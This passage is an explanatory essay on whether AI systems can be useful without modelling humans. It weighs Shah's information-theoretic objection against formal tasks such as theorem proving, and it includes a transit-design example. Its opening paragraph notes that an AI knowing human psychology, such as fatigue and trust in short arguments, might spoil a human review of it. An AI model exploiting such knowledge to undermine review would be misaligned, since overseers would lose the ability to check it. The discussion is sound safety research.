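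However much a system computes, it still can't answer a question that its evidence leaves open. For example, it couldn't deduce the English word for "tired" from a few facts. It might deduce from them that its makers get tired, make arithmetic mistakes and trust short arguments, since many kinds of limited mind might do so. A limit on the number of leaked bits therefore protects arbitrary details much better than it protects general psychology, and knowing the psychology may be enough to spoil a review.

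A bound on leakage may only need to hold for a limited time and for systems of limited ability. In Bensinger's transcript, Garrabrant says he definitely wouldn't want people to rely on technical AI without human models forever, because human values have to shape the future at some point. Shah agrees that a useful system need not scale to the greatest intelligence physics allows. If a system can't simulate its makers, the difficulty of deducing human psychology from scratch provides some protection, although nobody has measured it.

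A commenter on the transcript suggested limiting the ability itself, for instance with an AI that understands people only as well as a five-year-old does but has no limit on physical tasks. The commenter thought one might prove the limit by showing that a more powerful agent can simulate the AI but not vice versa. Such a proof would address the danger more directly than a count of bits, but the commenter gave no method for building the AI or carrying out the proof.

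### How many bits usefulness takes

A low ceiling might also keep out information the system needs. Shah raised this objection in 2019 in response to Kumar and Garrabrant's essay. An AI could have an enormous range of behaviors and goals, and each bit of information about what people want halves that range, so narrowing it to the behavior they want takes many bits. Shah argues that the most useful system is the one that receives the most bits and interprets them correctly, and that such a system will have a good model of humans even if nobody deliberately built one in. He concludes in his Alignment Newsletter that systems without human models won't be very useful and that people will use other techniques.

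Shah's example of a low-bit instruction is a general preference for plans with little impact on the world. It leaves most of the desired behavior unspecified, and he worries that a version strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would produce a system that never does anything. He also thinks many safety proposals seem to avoid human models only because their supporters argue that the proposals are safe, without showing how they would be useful.

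The argument is sound if every bit that narrows the range has to be about people, but a formal task can narrow it in another way. Suppose a proof is 10,000 bits long and only one string in $2^{1{,}000}$ of that length is a valid proof of the theorem. Finding one means narrowing the range by 1,000 bits. The developer supplies only the statement of the theorem and a proof checker, and the system gets those 1,000 bits by searching for the proof. The checker may be thousands of bits long, but it works for every theorem and consists almost entirely of logic.

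In the discussion after Shah and Garrabrant's debate, Donald Hobson said that the tasks that suit self-play, such as Go, are ones that a computer with unlimited time could solve by trying everything. Garrabrant imagined people doing science with a technical AI that had become very good at such tasks, and Hobson suggested a general solver for differential equations as an example. Garrabrant said he didn't know how to get from there to something like reliable brain scanning, but he found it plausible that people could turn building a quantum computer into mathematical questions.

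Shah accepts part of this reply. In 2019 he had already named systems with formal specifications as a possible exception, though he expected there to be a limit to how useful they could be. In the debate, he says that AI can almost certainly do some superhuman technical work without human models, and cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. He would still bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without human models.

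*Thoughts on Human Models* says the reply requires people, or systems that don't model people, to turn each useful task into a well-specified one that doesn't depend on people. The information about what people want then stays mostly with whoever chooses the tasks. Some of it reaches the system through the choice of theorem, so Shah's argument still rules out a system that is both useful and completely free of information about people.

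Designing the city transit network takes more information about people than proving a theorem and less than planning a marketing campaign. The designers could describe the passengers with ten numbers, such as how much a minute of waiting matters compared with a minute of walking. At ten bits each, that is 100 bits, and an optimizer could produce a sensible network from them. But as Kumar and Garrabrant warn, explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about. The ten numbers might not cover noise at night or wheelchair access, and the optimizer would then make both worse to save a minute. The designers could add a number for each omission they notice, and the total might never get near 16,000 bits. But they would have to notice the omissions themselves, because a system with no human model couldn't point them out.
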